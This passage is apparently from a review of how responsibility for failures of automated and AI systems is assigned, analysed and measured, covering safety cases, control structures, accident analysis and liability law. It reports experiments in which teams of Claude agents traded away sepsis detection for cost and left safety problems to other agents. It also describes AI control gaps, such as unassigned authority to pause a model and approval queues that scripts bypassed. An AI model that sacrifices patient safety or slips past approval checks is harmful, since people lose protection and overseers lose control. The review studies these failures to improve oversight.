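The York group was also helping develop a program for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within the next six months. The doctor can use the prediction as a second opinion during a consultation and is free to ignore it. No accident had happened, so the group had to use the responsibility model to predict where responsibility might fail.

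The weakness was in the training data, which came from many years of patient records from many clinics. Among records that included a measure of deprivation, those from less deprived patients outnumbered those from more deprived patients by about 20 to 1. About 15% of the more deprived patients' data was missing, compared with about 5% for the others. The program could therefore be less accurate for more deprived patients, and a wrong prediction of low risk might leave someone untreated before a heart attack.

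Nobody had been obviously careless. Staff kept the records to look after patients, and no one had the job of collecting data to train an AI system. A single missed blood test also makes almost no difference to a large database. Ryan and colleagues compare this to the "problem of insignificant hands", in which each person's contribution is tiny but the total is harmful. They suggest it would still be reasonable to ask clinics why data was missing if the answers led to better record-keeping.

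The analysis produced a new duty, compensating for bias, which the group assigned to the AI developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values and can describe the bias that remains. If the program still performs badly for some patients, the developer is answerable for insufficient training and testing, but may be able to show that nobody could reasonably have done more.

The doctor's position improved less. An extract from the analysis in *What's my role?* lists seven possible problems, including bugs in software tools and predictions that conflict with the doctor's own view. For four of them, the proposed remedies include relying on clinical expertise. The doctor was also supposed to look at the program's explanations, which list the patient data that most influenced a prediction. But some items could have a similar influence whether the predicted risk was high or low, so the explanation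 might not help. Ryan and colleagues warn that these extra tasks could overload doctors and lengthen consultations, and that the program may increase the burden of risk it was meant to reduce for doctors.

A method intended to prevent liability sinks had therefore revealed a potential one without removing it. But a doctor who has seen the model at least knows to question a reassuring prediction for a patient from a deprived area, and can explain a decision to overrule it.

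### Putting the models into a safety case

Ryan and colleagues propose including their models in the safety-case evidence given to a regulator or independent assessor. The initial model would show who has each safety task. The analysed model would show how those people might fall short, what the developers changed as a result, and what risk remains. For the diabetes program, the evidence would include the original gap in responsibility for the data, the developer's new duty, and the remaining bias.

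After an accident, a court might use the safety case to work out what each person was supposed to do. An engineer could point to completed tasks as some evidence of reasonable care, but any duty the engineer had neglected would also be set out in writing.

A model cannot show that anyone performed a duty. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP13. In-Service Safety Management System* sets a higher standard, under which a safety case should identify the management arrangements that safety depends on and show that they are in place and effective. To meet it, the diabetes program's developer would need to show that the compensation for bias had been carried out and had made predictions for deprived patients more accurate.

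The evidence for the York method consists of these two examples, an accident whose causes were already public and a program that some of the researchers were building. Experts who discussed the method with the researchers reacted positively, but the group has not run a formal study with safety engineers or tried the method on a real safety case. Nobody yet knows whether a different team would find the same gaps.

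Mao and colleagues have gone a little further with a method for software that uses generative AI. Analysts compare what the system does with the role of each person who oversees it, look for gaps in responsibility, and write requirements for human oversight to close them. They record in a table how each gap led to its requirement. In a user study, experts rated the resulting documents higher on average than those from a standard method on six of seven measures. However, most participants were students, and no company has tried the method on a real project. The ratings also did not measure whether the documents lead to good oversight.

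### Finding missing controllers in documents

The York analysts could ask colleagues how the diabetes program worked, but an outsider may have only published documents. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Cody Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis, suits this situation because it starts from a written description of how people intend to run a system. It uses the same control loops as STPA. For every control action in the text, the analyst looks for a controller, a controlled process and feedback. The analyst also checks whether someone is responsible for each safety duty and whether the controllers coordinate with one another.

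Suppose the resin plant's operating manual includes the sentence "new versions undergo review before installation". The sentence describes a control action, the review, but doesn't identify a controller to carry it out. Most readers would miss the omission because the sentence sounds complete. A STECA analyst would record the controller as absent, and someone at the plant would then have to find out whose job the review was.

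Carlucci and colleagues used STECA for their study of AI developers, whose results included the four control actions without a named executor. No AI company publishes the kind of description that STECA needs, so they wrote one for a generic company, using safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports and legislation. They turned it into a table of 21 control relationships and labelled each element as explicit, implied or absent. These are the four relationships with no controller:

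| Control action | Further details in the sources | Stated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources a model can access | A model's access can expand over time | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and summarise it each quarter | California law requires this | None |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model if confidence in it drops | The company may fall back on a weaker, trusted model or on people | None |
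| Report safety incidents to the regulator | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | The incident itself |

These blanks mean that the public record names nobody, but someone may still be doing the work. Carlucci and colleagues point out, though, that an outsider should be able to verify duties that the law imposes. A regulator could find out by asking each company who holds these four roles.

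Naming a controller would not necessarily complete the control loop, because the controller also needs feedback. The sources mention an executive safety officer who makes decisions about scaling up models and can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit. Carlucci and colleagues found no stated feedback for either decision. Such an officer resembles an accountable manager whom everyone can identify but who may not receive the information needed to decide well.

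They also found that the sources describe ways to restrict AI agents, such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but do not identify who writes the rules being enforced. If nobody has that job, the gradual build-up of exceptions described in their FRAM analysis may go unnoticed.

Their finding that nobody has authority to narrow a deployment needs some qualification. In their own table, the safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of a deployment when making scaling decisions. The missing power seems to be narrower: pulling a model back after people have started using it. Leaving that power unassigned matters because someone may have to use it in a hurry.

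In the second of two stages of analysis, Carlucci and colleagues compare the requirements from the first with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts. They mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and treat every "unknown" as something the company should disclose. Because some of this information could help an attacker, they suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence.

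### Matching responsibility to control

A company could fill in every blank in such a table and still choose people who can't do the job. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of research on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that organisations may turn a principle such as human control into logs and checklists that show control only on paper.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of AI agents that write software, recommends matching responsibility to a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. Jarmak takes this principle from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues and turns it into a test. For each accountable role, the organisation lists what the person can authorise, change, stop or reverse, then tries out those powers on a real action. The tester should use that person's own account, because a demonstration by an administrator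 with wider permissions proves very little.

The person responsible needs authority, access to information, working tools and enough time, and lacking any one of them can make the others useless. An engineer may have permission to cancel a software release but be unable to see the data that would show why it is dangerous. A command to undo a change does not help if the change has already had an irreversible effect. Time matters a great deal with fast automation, though it is not among the four conditions for control that Thomas drew from Ashby. Vasquez had the authority and the brakes to stop the car, but the software's alert came too late to help her.

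When responsibility exceeds control, Jarmak sees two coherent remedies:

1. Repair the role by giving the person the missing authority, access, tools or time, without granting more access than the work requires.
2. Move the responsibility to whoever already has that control.

Suppose the resin plant's control engineer has to approve new versions but cannot see the supplier's test data. The company could negotiate access to the data and give the engineer time to study it. If the supplier refuses, the company could make the supplier's specialist the approver and write that duty into the contract. This may be quicker, but the regulator might then have to question someone outside the company. The specialist would also need to know how the reactor behaves and have the power to delay a release. Otherwise the specialist, like the engineer, would be responsible for a decision without the means to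 make it well.

The plant's approval record named a software account, and Jarmak describes a way to avoid this in a data-access service. When someone asks an AI agent for data, the agent uses that person's identity and permissions, and the log records the person's name. But the request fails if the person lacks a permission that a shared account would have had. The arrangement also suits pipelines less well, since a pipeline may start at night without anyone asking.

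Approval steps need tests too. Jarmak built a queue meant to hold certain actions until a person approved them, and found that missing components let scripts bypass it. Another of Jarmak's systems had a check meant to block any code change until someone had reproduced the fault, but the check stopped working when a required program was missing. A diagram would have shown a working control in both cases. Jarmak therefore recommends disabling each part of an approval system in a safe environment and checking that a rejected action still cannot go ahead.

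Jarmak cites research suggesting that the problem is common in government. Green (2022) compared 41 policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. The evidence for Jarmak's own test is much thinner. By Jarmak's account, it rests on two sources, neither of them strong. One is conceptual, and the other is interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance, which revealed gaps between what they expected and what the cars did. Jarmak does not estimate how often responsibility and control fail to match in software companies.

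### Naming a safety lead

The evidence for most of these methods is a few examples worked by the people who developed or adapted them, and those examples do not test whether assigning responsibility makes a system safer. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this in experiments on teams of AI agents instead of people.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

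A single agent usually gave more weight to safety than a team did. Each team had a manager, which divided the work, and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The difference was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 and 1 for the remaining two.

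Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the manager made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program's safety and could edit any part of it. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work. The table gives the estimated gains over an ordinary team across the five models. The last column shows how much of each gain remained after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it.

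| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain remaining (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's benefit seems to come from those three activities. In ordinary teams, agents tended to stay within their own tasks, so they were less likely to run the whole program and more likely to ignore a problem or leave it to another agent. The document barely changed how often agents tested the program or found harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

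Two other arrangements were less successful. In one, the researchers told every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and to fix any problem, wherever it came from. This did not reliably close the gap, although each coder had much the same power as a safety lead. Giving the duty to one agent worked better than giving it to eight, as one would expect from the literature on many hands. In the other, coders had to refer safety concerns to the manager, which, unlike the coders, had no tools for editing files. This did not reliably close the gap either. The result fits Jarmak's principle, but the experiment did not isolate the manager's lack of tools as the cause.

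On the sepsis task, the safety lead was less dependable with two of the five models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, a lead alone helped inconsistently. A lead and a document together brought teams to within a few points of a single agent on every model except one. The three activities explained the gap less well there. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised one model's ethics scores above those of a single agent, but another AI model did the scoring.

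The explanation for the sepsis results also depends on an AI model, which read the agents' transcripts and recorded which agent tested, discovered or fixed what. The model had access to the outcome of each run, which might have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each positive finding with a quotation. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models. Engineers have careers and colleagues and may resent an appointed safety lead, so a company should not assume that they would respond as the agents did.

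Under the York group's rule, the safety lead in these experiments could be a cause of the result but could never be held accountable for it. If a hospital used the sepsis program and it missed a patient, someone would have to explain why the program allowed more missed cases to save money. The agents made that choice themselves because their instructions set two incompatible goals. The hospital would need someone with the authority to choose between those goals before the agents started work.

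## How can responsibility be worked out after a failure?

If the hospital's program misses a patient, investigators have to work backwards from the harm using only the evidence that somebody kept. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could determine how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg at each moment because the test car had stored its classifications and predicted paths. An ordinary car's event recorder would have been much less useful. The original US standard for these devices called for only five seconds of data before a crash, such as speed and braking. Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and investigators could not have learned from speed and braking alone that it kept discarding her past positions.

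### Records and logs

A useful log lets investigators find out where the control loop went wrong, what the people involved could have known, and who authorised the controller.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings, as the controller received them | Whether the feedback was wrong |
| The controller's estimate of the state of the process | Whether it misread good feedback |
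| Each command, and what the equipment then did | Whether a correct command had no effect |
| The exact program version, with its training data and tests | Why the program behaved as it did |
| What the operator's display showed, and how the operator responded | What a person could have known and done |
| Earlier alarms, both true and false | Whether it was reasonable to doubt an alarm |
| The name, authority and reasons of whoever approved the version | Who has to explain the decision |

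Engineers can run a saved program again on the same inputs, provided they also have any random numbers it used, but they cannot replay an operator's thinking. Someone who knows that a vessel buckled may sincerely remember having worried about it, so a note written before the accident is better evidence of what they thought than an interview afterwards. A record of the display shows only what the operator could have seen, but in the Tempe crash a camera facing Vasquez also showed where she was looking.

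Missing records can hinder even a well-funded inquiry. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the bolts that held it in place. Boeing could not produce a record of this work, which made it hard for the NTSB to identify who had done it. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the flight before anyone switched it off. The accident did not involve an automated controller, but investigators would face the same problem at a plant that overwrites its approval records.

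### CAST

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, set out CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which applies STAMP to an accident that has already happened. An analysis has five parts:

1. The investigators define the system, the loss and the hazard. They list the events without judging them, and write down the questions that each event raises.
2. They draw the control structure that was supposed to prevent the hazard.
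3. For each controller, they establish its duties, what it did, what feedback it had, what it believed about the process, and what pressures it faced.
4. They look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, a weak safety culture, or gradual changes that nobody noticed.
5. They recommend improvements, give each one to somebody to carry out, and arrange for feedback on whether it works.

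In the third part, investigators assume that people did not intend to cause an accident. If an action looks foolish, they take this as a sign that they do not yet understand what the person knew. They can examine a program similarly, by finding out what in its process model led to the command. The table applies this to the resin plant, with some invented details.

| Controller | What it did | Why this made sense at the time | Further question |
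|---|---|---|---|
| Valve program | Kept the valve shut | Its temperature estimate followed the sensor that read too low | Why did its training include no disagreeing sensors? |
| Training pipeline | Installed the version | The version passed every test, and the approval record had an entry | Who decided that any entry would do? |
| Control engineer | Did not review the version | The engineer believed that the supplier did this | Who should have told the engineer otherwise? |
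| Supplier | Did not review the version | The contract gave this job to the plant | Did the supplier know that the plant was not doing it? |
| Plant manager | Did not assign the review to anyone | Status reports showed every version passing | Who chose what the reports contained? |

Investigators use the last column to work their way up the control structure. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson sorts causes into three levels: the events that directly produced a loss, the conditions behind those events, and the systemic factors that allowed the conditions to arise. The events are usually specific to one accident, but the systemic factors can affect a whole company or industry.

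One of Leveson's examples is the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, which followed the overfilling of a tower. The operators had inadequate procedures, broken alarms and level sensors, and a control board that gave inaccurate information. The company had not acted on serious risks identified in its own audits, and staff felt discouraged from reporting safety problems. Leveson also lists diffusion of responsibility among the causes. An inquiry that looked only at the operators' actions would have left these problems in place.

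An inquiry that looks for someone to blame is easy to conduct, because investigators can almost always find an operator's error if they look for one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, lists a focus on blame and "root cause seduction" among the common traps in understanding accidents. In root cause seduction, the belief in a single root cause gives investigators an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's error or a technical fault, fix that, and later see the same accident again. A focus on blame also gives witnesses a reason to say less. CAST analysts therefore avoid phrases such as "failed to" and "should have", because using them means judging a decision by information that arrived later.

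Leaving blame out of an investigation helps accountability to the extent that it produces a fuller explanation, and CAST requires managers and regulators, as well as operators, to explain their conduct. But a report in which everyone's conduct made sense can seem to clear everyone. "Production pressure" may be a true explanation, but a regulator can only question or fine people and organizations. If the plant manager had ignored three warnings that nobody reviewed new versions, a good CAST report would record the warnings and why the manager ignored them, but leave someone else to decide whether the manager was at fault. The company therefore needs a second inquiry with the power to impose consequences, because the CAST report explains the accident without holding anyone accountable for it.

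### Degree of responsibility

CAST does not rank the contributions to an accident, and the York group's test establishes only whether something was a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a number. They represent an accident with variables, such as whether a pump worked, and equations that show how each variable depends on others. For each actor, they then look for the fewest other facts that would have to be different for the actor's conduct to become decisive. If that number is *k*, the actor's degree of responsibility is

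1 / (*k* + 1)

An actor's conduct is decisive if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome. With any imagined changes to other factors, the outcome must also still occur if the actor behaves as they really did. Conduct that was not a cause has a responsibility score of 0.

In an election that a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive and scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each vote scores 1/6.

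Now suppose that three safeguards fail at the resin plant on the same night, and a different contractor maintains each one. The result depends on how the safeguards fit together:

- **The harm needed all three failures.** The plant has three separate cooling systems, and any one of them could have saved the vessel. Repairing a single system would therefore have prevented the damage. For each contractor *k* = 0, and each scores 1.
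- **Any one failure was enough.** The plant has a single cooling system that needs a working sensor, pump and valve. With all three broken, repairing the valve alone changes nothing. The valve becomes decisive only if the sensor and the pump both work, so *k* = 2 and its contractor scores 1/3. The same is true of the other two.

The scores add up to 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A contractor in the first case cannot claim to be responsible for only a third of the failure. In the second case, each additional broken part lowers the scores of the others, which is an uncomfortable result. With twelve essential parts broken, each would score 1/12.

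Engineers can also use the number before an accident. If a component's degree of responsibility for keeping the reactor cool is 1, the plant has no backup for it. But calculating the number for a large system may be impractical. Chockler and Halpern prove that the general problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

People seem to judge responsibility in a somewhat similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how participants would assign responsibility within a group better than two alternatives did. One alternative was based only on whether a person's action was decisive as things stood, and the other on how far the person's count was from the right answer. This is evidence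 about people's intuitions in a simple game where everyone knows the rules and the facts.

### Degree of blame

A person can be fully responsible in this sense even if they had no reason to expect harm. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed before acting. For each situation the person considered possible, the analyst multiplies the degree of responsibility by the probability the person gave that situation, then adds up the results.

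In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the control engineer at the resin plant had approved the new version without reading its test results, which would have shown that nobody had tested it with conflicting sensor readings.

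| Possible situation | Engineer's responsibility for overheating | Probability, without reading the results | Probability, after reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version is sound | 0 | 90% | 40% |
| The version is flawed | 1 | 6% | 50% |
| The version is flawed and the pump is broken, and either would overheat the vessel | 1/2 | 4% | 10% |

The engineer's degree of blame is (0.06 × 1) + (0.04 × 1/2) = 0.08 based on what the engineer actually believed. It is (0.50 × 1) + (0.10 × 1/2) = 0.55 based on what the engineer would have believed after reading the results. If the version was flawed and the pump was working, the engineer's degree of responsibility is 1 whichever beliefs are used.

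The engineer's own beliefs are a poor basis for assessing blame, because using them would reward the engineer for not reading. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked. An analyst can also use what the person believes after the event. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later treatment of the same ideas, describes this as the natural choice for people assessing their own blame. The formula works with any of these sets of beliefs and does not specify which to use.

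It also leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. The engineer might have approved a doubtful version because the one already running was more dangerous. No log contains percentages like those in the table, so an investigator would have to estimate them from what the engineer had read and heard by the time of the decision, probably with a large margin of error.

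### The human share of a joint decision

Many operators make thousands of decisions with the help of an automated warning. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the outcome comes from the person and not from the machine. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a person takes each possible action *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the entropy of the person's choice is

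H(X) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

It is 1 bit for two equally likely actions and 0 for an action that never varies. When the system only advises and the person decides, the person's causal responsibility is

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where Y is the system's advice and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the advice is known. The general version replaces X with the action finally carried out, and Y with everything the automation observed, concluded and selected.

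Someone who always follows the advice scores 0, and someone whose choices are unrelated to it scores 1. Suppose an alarm sounds half the time, and an operator follows its advice nine times out of ten, whether it sounds or not. The operator's choice has an entropy of 1 bit, of which about 0.47 bits remain once the advice is known. The operator's share is therefore about 47%, although the operator overrules the system only 10% of the time.

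The measure assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time and that a long record is typical of their behaviour. Learning or fatigue would violate these assumptions. To predict the share, Douer and Meyer also assume that the person is rational and knows exactly how reliable the system is.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested such predictions on students who played quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it represented an intact item or a defective one. Defective items were usually longer. A red or green square showed an automated system's verdict. The first experiment had 60 students and varied how well they could tell the lengths apart and how accurate the system was.

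| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, with 30 students of low ability, Douer and Meyer repeated the condition with the largest error and found a human share of 43% instead of the predicted 12%. They also tested an accurate system with a very cautious setting, which flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. The students relied on it much less, and their share was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

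Across all six conditions, the predicted and measured shares of responsibility rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. The predictions were not always close, though, and one was off by more than 30 percentage points in both experiments. The less able students overestimated themselves. With the accurate system in the first experiment, they would have done better if they had ignored the rectangle and obeyed the coloured square. Their share of responsibility was high because they made the decisions worse.

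The measure captures how far a person's choices vary independently of the machine, but not how well the person does the job. A reviewer who tossed a coin would score 1, while a careful reviewer who checked everything and agreed with an excellent system every time would score 0. The measure is still useful for exposing token oversight. If a hospital's records show that doctors' decisions almost never differ from a program's advice, the hospital should at least check whether the doctors are able to disagree.

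Investigators usually have to explain a single decision, for which entropy cannot be calculated. The Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. Its chief executive resigned, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its risk systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, question whether people should always have to resign in such cases, since many warning systems produce frequent false alarms. They propose two measures of human responsibility for a single event.

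The first measures how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three estimates of the danger: one from the system's warning alone (S), one from the person's own observation alone (O), and one that combines both correctly (B). The person's share is

D(B, S) / [D(B, S) + D(B, O)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second measure rates how reasonable the action was. It is *e* raised to the power of the expected value of the chosen action minus that of the best available action, so the best action scores 1 and a much worse one scores close to 0.

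In the worked example, a real danger is present 20% of the time. The system detects 69% of real dangers and gives a false warning in 7% of harmless cases. It gives a warning, which alone makes the probability of danger 72%. The operator sees strong evidence that there is no danger, which alone would make the probability 1%. Combined correctly, the two give a probability of 8%. The operator ignores the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. The operator supplied 79% of the information, and scored 1 for reasonableness because ignoring the warning had by far the higher expected value.

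An operator who was right to ignore a warning will sometimes cause harm, and it is useful to be able to show this with figures. To do so, the investigator needs to know what the operator saw, how often the system had been wrong, and how bad each possible mistake would have been. The second score also depends on the units used to measure value. An action that is 1 unit worse than the best action scores 37%, but if the analyst uses units ten times as large, the same difference becomes 0.1 and the score rises to 90%.

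### The Accountability Horizon

All these measures assume that investigators can give responsibility to somebody. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which this is sometimes impossible. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and set out four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the members:

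- **Attributability:** a member bears responsibility only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given the member's action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one AI agent, and if every AI agent in such a loop is sufficiently autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, which measure how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They also assume that each agent's behaviour mixes following human wishes with following its own policy, that the loop settles into a single stable pattern, and that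 members can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it.

Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop and *a* the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, and that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability axiom, the shares of all *n* members then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). This total is less than 1 whenever

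*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

which contradicts completeness. The right-hand side is the "Accountability Horizon". For a loop of three, it is about 0.67. If the least autonomous agent scores 0.7, the three members can bear at most 0.9 between them, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The contradiction follows from the limit on foresight, but that limit does not hold in general. A member who has no idea what the others will do can still be nearly certain of an outcome that almost always happens. The appendix includes the ordinary probability of the outcome at the start of its derivation of the limit but leaves it out of the final formula.

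Another weakness is that the foreseeability axiom is too strict for accidents, which are rare. Suppose that a plant has no AI, and that each of the three people who could have prevented an accident reasonably thought it had a 1% chance of happening. Under the axiom, their shares of responsibility could add up to no more than 3%, so responsibility could not be fully divided even without AI. In safety work, however, people regularly answer for small risks that they chose to take.

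It is also doubtful that many real organisations meet the theorem's conditions. Tibebu and Shemtaga give three examples with invented figures. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading programs 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67. The third example, a system that advises elected officials, has no feedback loop. They get a score above the threshold only by increasing the trading programs' autonomy. Their simulations of 3,000 randomly generated groups check that the formulas agree with one another but provide no evidence about real organisations.

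At the resin plant, the training pipeline, the valve program and the control engineer could form a loop of three. To cross the threshold, each automated controller would have to spend more than two-thirds of the time doing things the engineer would not approve. Few companies would knowingly keep such a plant running. The manager and the supplier would also affect the outcome from outside the loop, so they could bear some of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole. Companies already answer to regulators in that way.

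### Choosing a model and finding a duty

Two investigators can apply the same formula correctly and get different results, because each must choose which events to include. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, Suzy and Billy each score 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0. Suzy then scores 1, or 1/2 if the analyst excludes the case in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses.

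The neglected cooling system raises the same problem. If one company maintained all twelve broken parts, an analyst could treat them as twelve separate failures and give each a score of 1/12, or treat the company's neglect as a single cause and give it a score of 1. The second model seems fairer because the company made one decision about maintenance, but the formula doesn't require it. The company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer the first model because its scores are lower.

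Formulas that measure causes also cannot identify who ought to have acted. Suppose an operator and a visiting cleaner were both in the building on the night of the accident, and either could have saved the vessel by opening the valve by hand. Neither did, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. A cleaner who did not know what the valve was for might have a lower degree of blame, but one who happened to understand the temperature gauge could have the same degree of blame as the operator.

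The difference between them is that watching the reactor was the operator's job. To handle cases like this, Porter and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility from role, legal and moral responsibility. Investigators have to work out the operator's duty from job descriptions, contracts, regulations and ordinary practice. When these conflict, as the supplier's contract and the control engineer's understanding of it did, a court may have to decide which counts.

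## Whom does the law hold liable?

Courts usually rule on conflicting duties because somebody wants compensation or a prosecutor wants a conviction. Suppose the vessel at the resin plant had burst instead of buckling, and hot resin had burned a delivery driver in the yard. The driver would want money for medical bills and lost wages, and an explanation of why the valve stayed shut. The law offers several ways to get the money, but few guarantee an explanation.

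### What the driver would have to prove

| Kind of liability | Who may be liable | What the driver or prosecutor must prove | Difficulty with an automated controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault (negligence) | The company, the supplier or an individual | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and harm that resulted from it | Showing what a careful person would have foreseen |
| Vicarious | The careless person's employer | An employee's civil wrong, closely connected with the job | A program cannot commit a civil wrong |
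| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | A defect, the damage, and a causal link between them | Showing that learned behaviour is a defect |
| Criminal | An individual or a company | Every element of the offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Nobody may have had the necessary knowledge or intent |

The driver has a fairly good negligence claim against the resin company, which ran a program that nobody had reviewed. The claim would be weaker if the company had followed the supplier's instructions. Burton and colleagues describe this as the position in English law, and other common-law countries have similar rules. To sue the supplier for negligence, the driver would have to show that it should have foreseen the risk when it released the program, for example because its tests were inadequate. Releasing a product with a known risk may still not breach the supplier's duty of care if customers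 genuinely want the product, it is as safe as it can be at reasonable cost, and the danger is proportionate to the benefits.

Under vicarious liability, the driver would not have to prove that the company itself was careless, but would still have to prove that an employee was. The control engineer reasonably believed that the supplier reviewed new versions, so there may be no careless employee.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability, so a claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. People know that coffee is hot, so its heat is not a defect. Burton and colleagues think courts will make a similar allowance for well-known dangers of autonomous systems. The Act probably does not cover software unless it comes on a physical medium, which could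 exclude software installed over the internet. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, or that the science of the time could not have revealed it.

Most harm from autonomous systems would not be a crime even if a person had caused it, and criminal law rarely punishes unintentional, non-fatal injuries. If the driver had died, British prosecutors could consider the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A company is guilty if it grossly breaches a duty of care, the breach causes a death, and the way its senior management organised its activities is a substantial part of the breach. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any one manager was personally guilty, which makes the offence better suited to the problem of many hands. The court can order a convicted company to publicise what it did.

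### Tech neutrality

The liability gap that Burton and colleagues identified gives companies a reason to replace employees with machines, and could encourage them to do so even when the machine is less safe than the person it replaces.

Burton and colleagues propose that the law of civil wrongs should be "tech neutral", meaning that it should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that poses the same risk to others as the old one. They would do this by creating a statutory form of vicarious liability. Courts would treat an autonomous system as a person only to make its user liable, and the system could not own property, sue or hold rights. Strengthening claims against manufacturers would not be enough, they argue, because the firm that chose the machine would still avoid a cost it would have borne for an employee. They also warn that giving victims claims they would not have had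 against a human worker could discourage safer machines.

The proposal works best where a court can compare the machine with a person doing the same job. A court knows what a careful taxi driver does at a crossing, but it may have no human standard for a program that adjusts a valve many times a minute. The proposal also deals mainly with payment. An employer can pay for an employee's mistake without explaining why it hired or trained the employee as it did, and a company could likewise pay for a machine's mistake without explaining why it chose or trained the machine as it did.

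### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union has focused on claims against manufacturers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and addresses several difficulties the burned driver would face in Britain.

| Difficulty | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| Software may not count as a product | Software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer |
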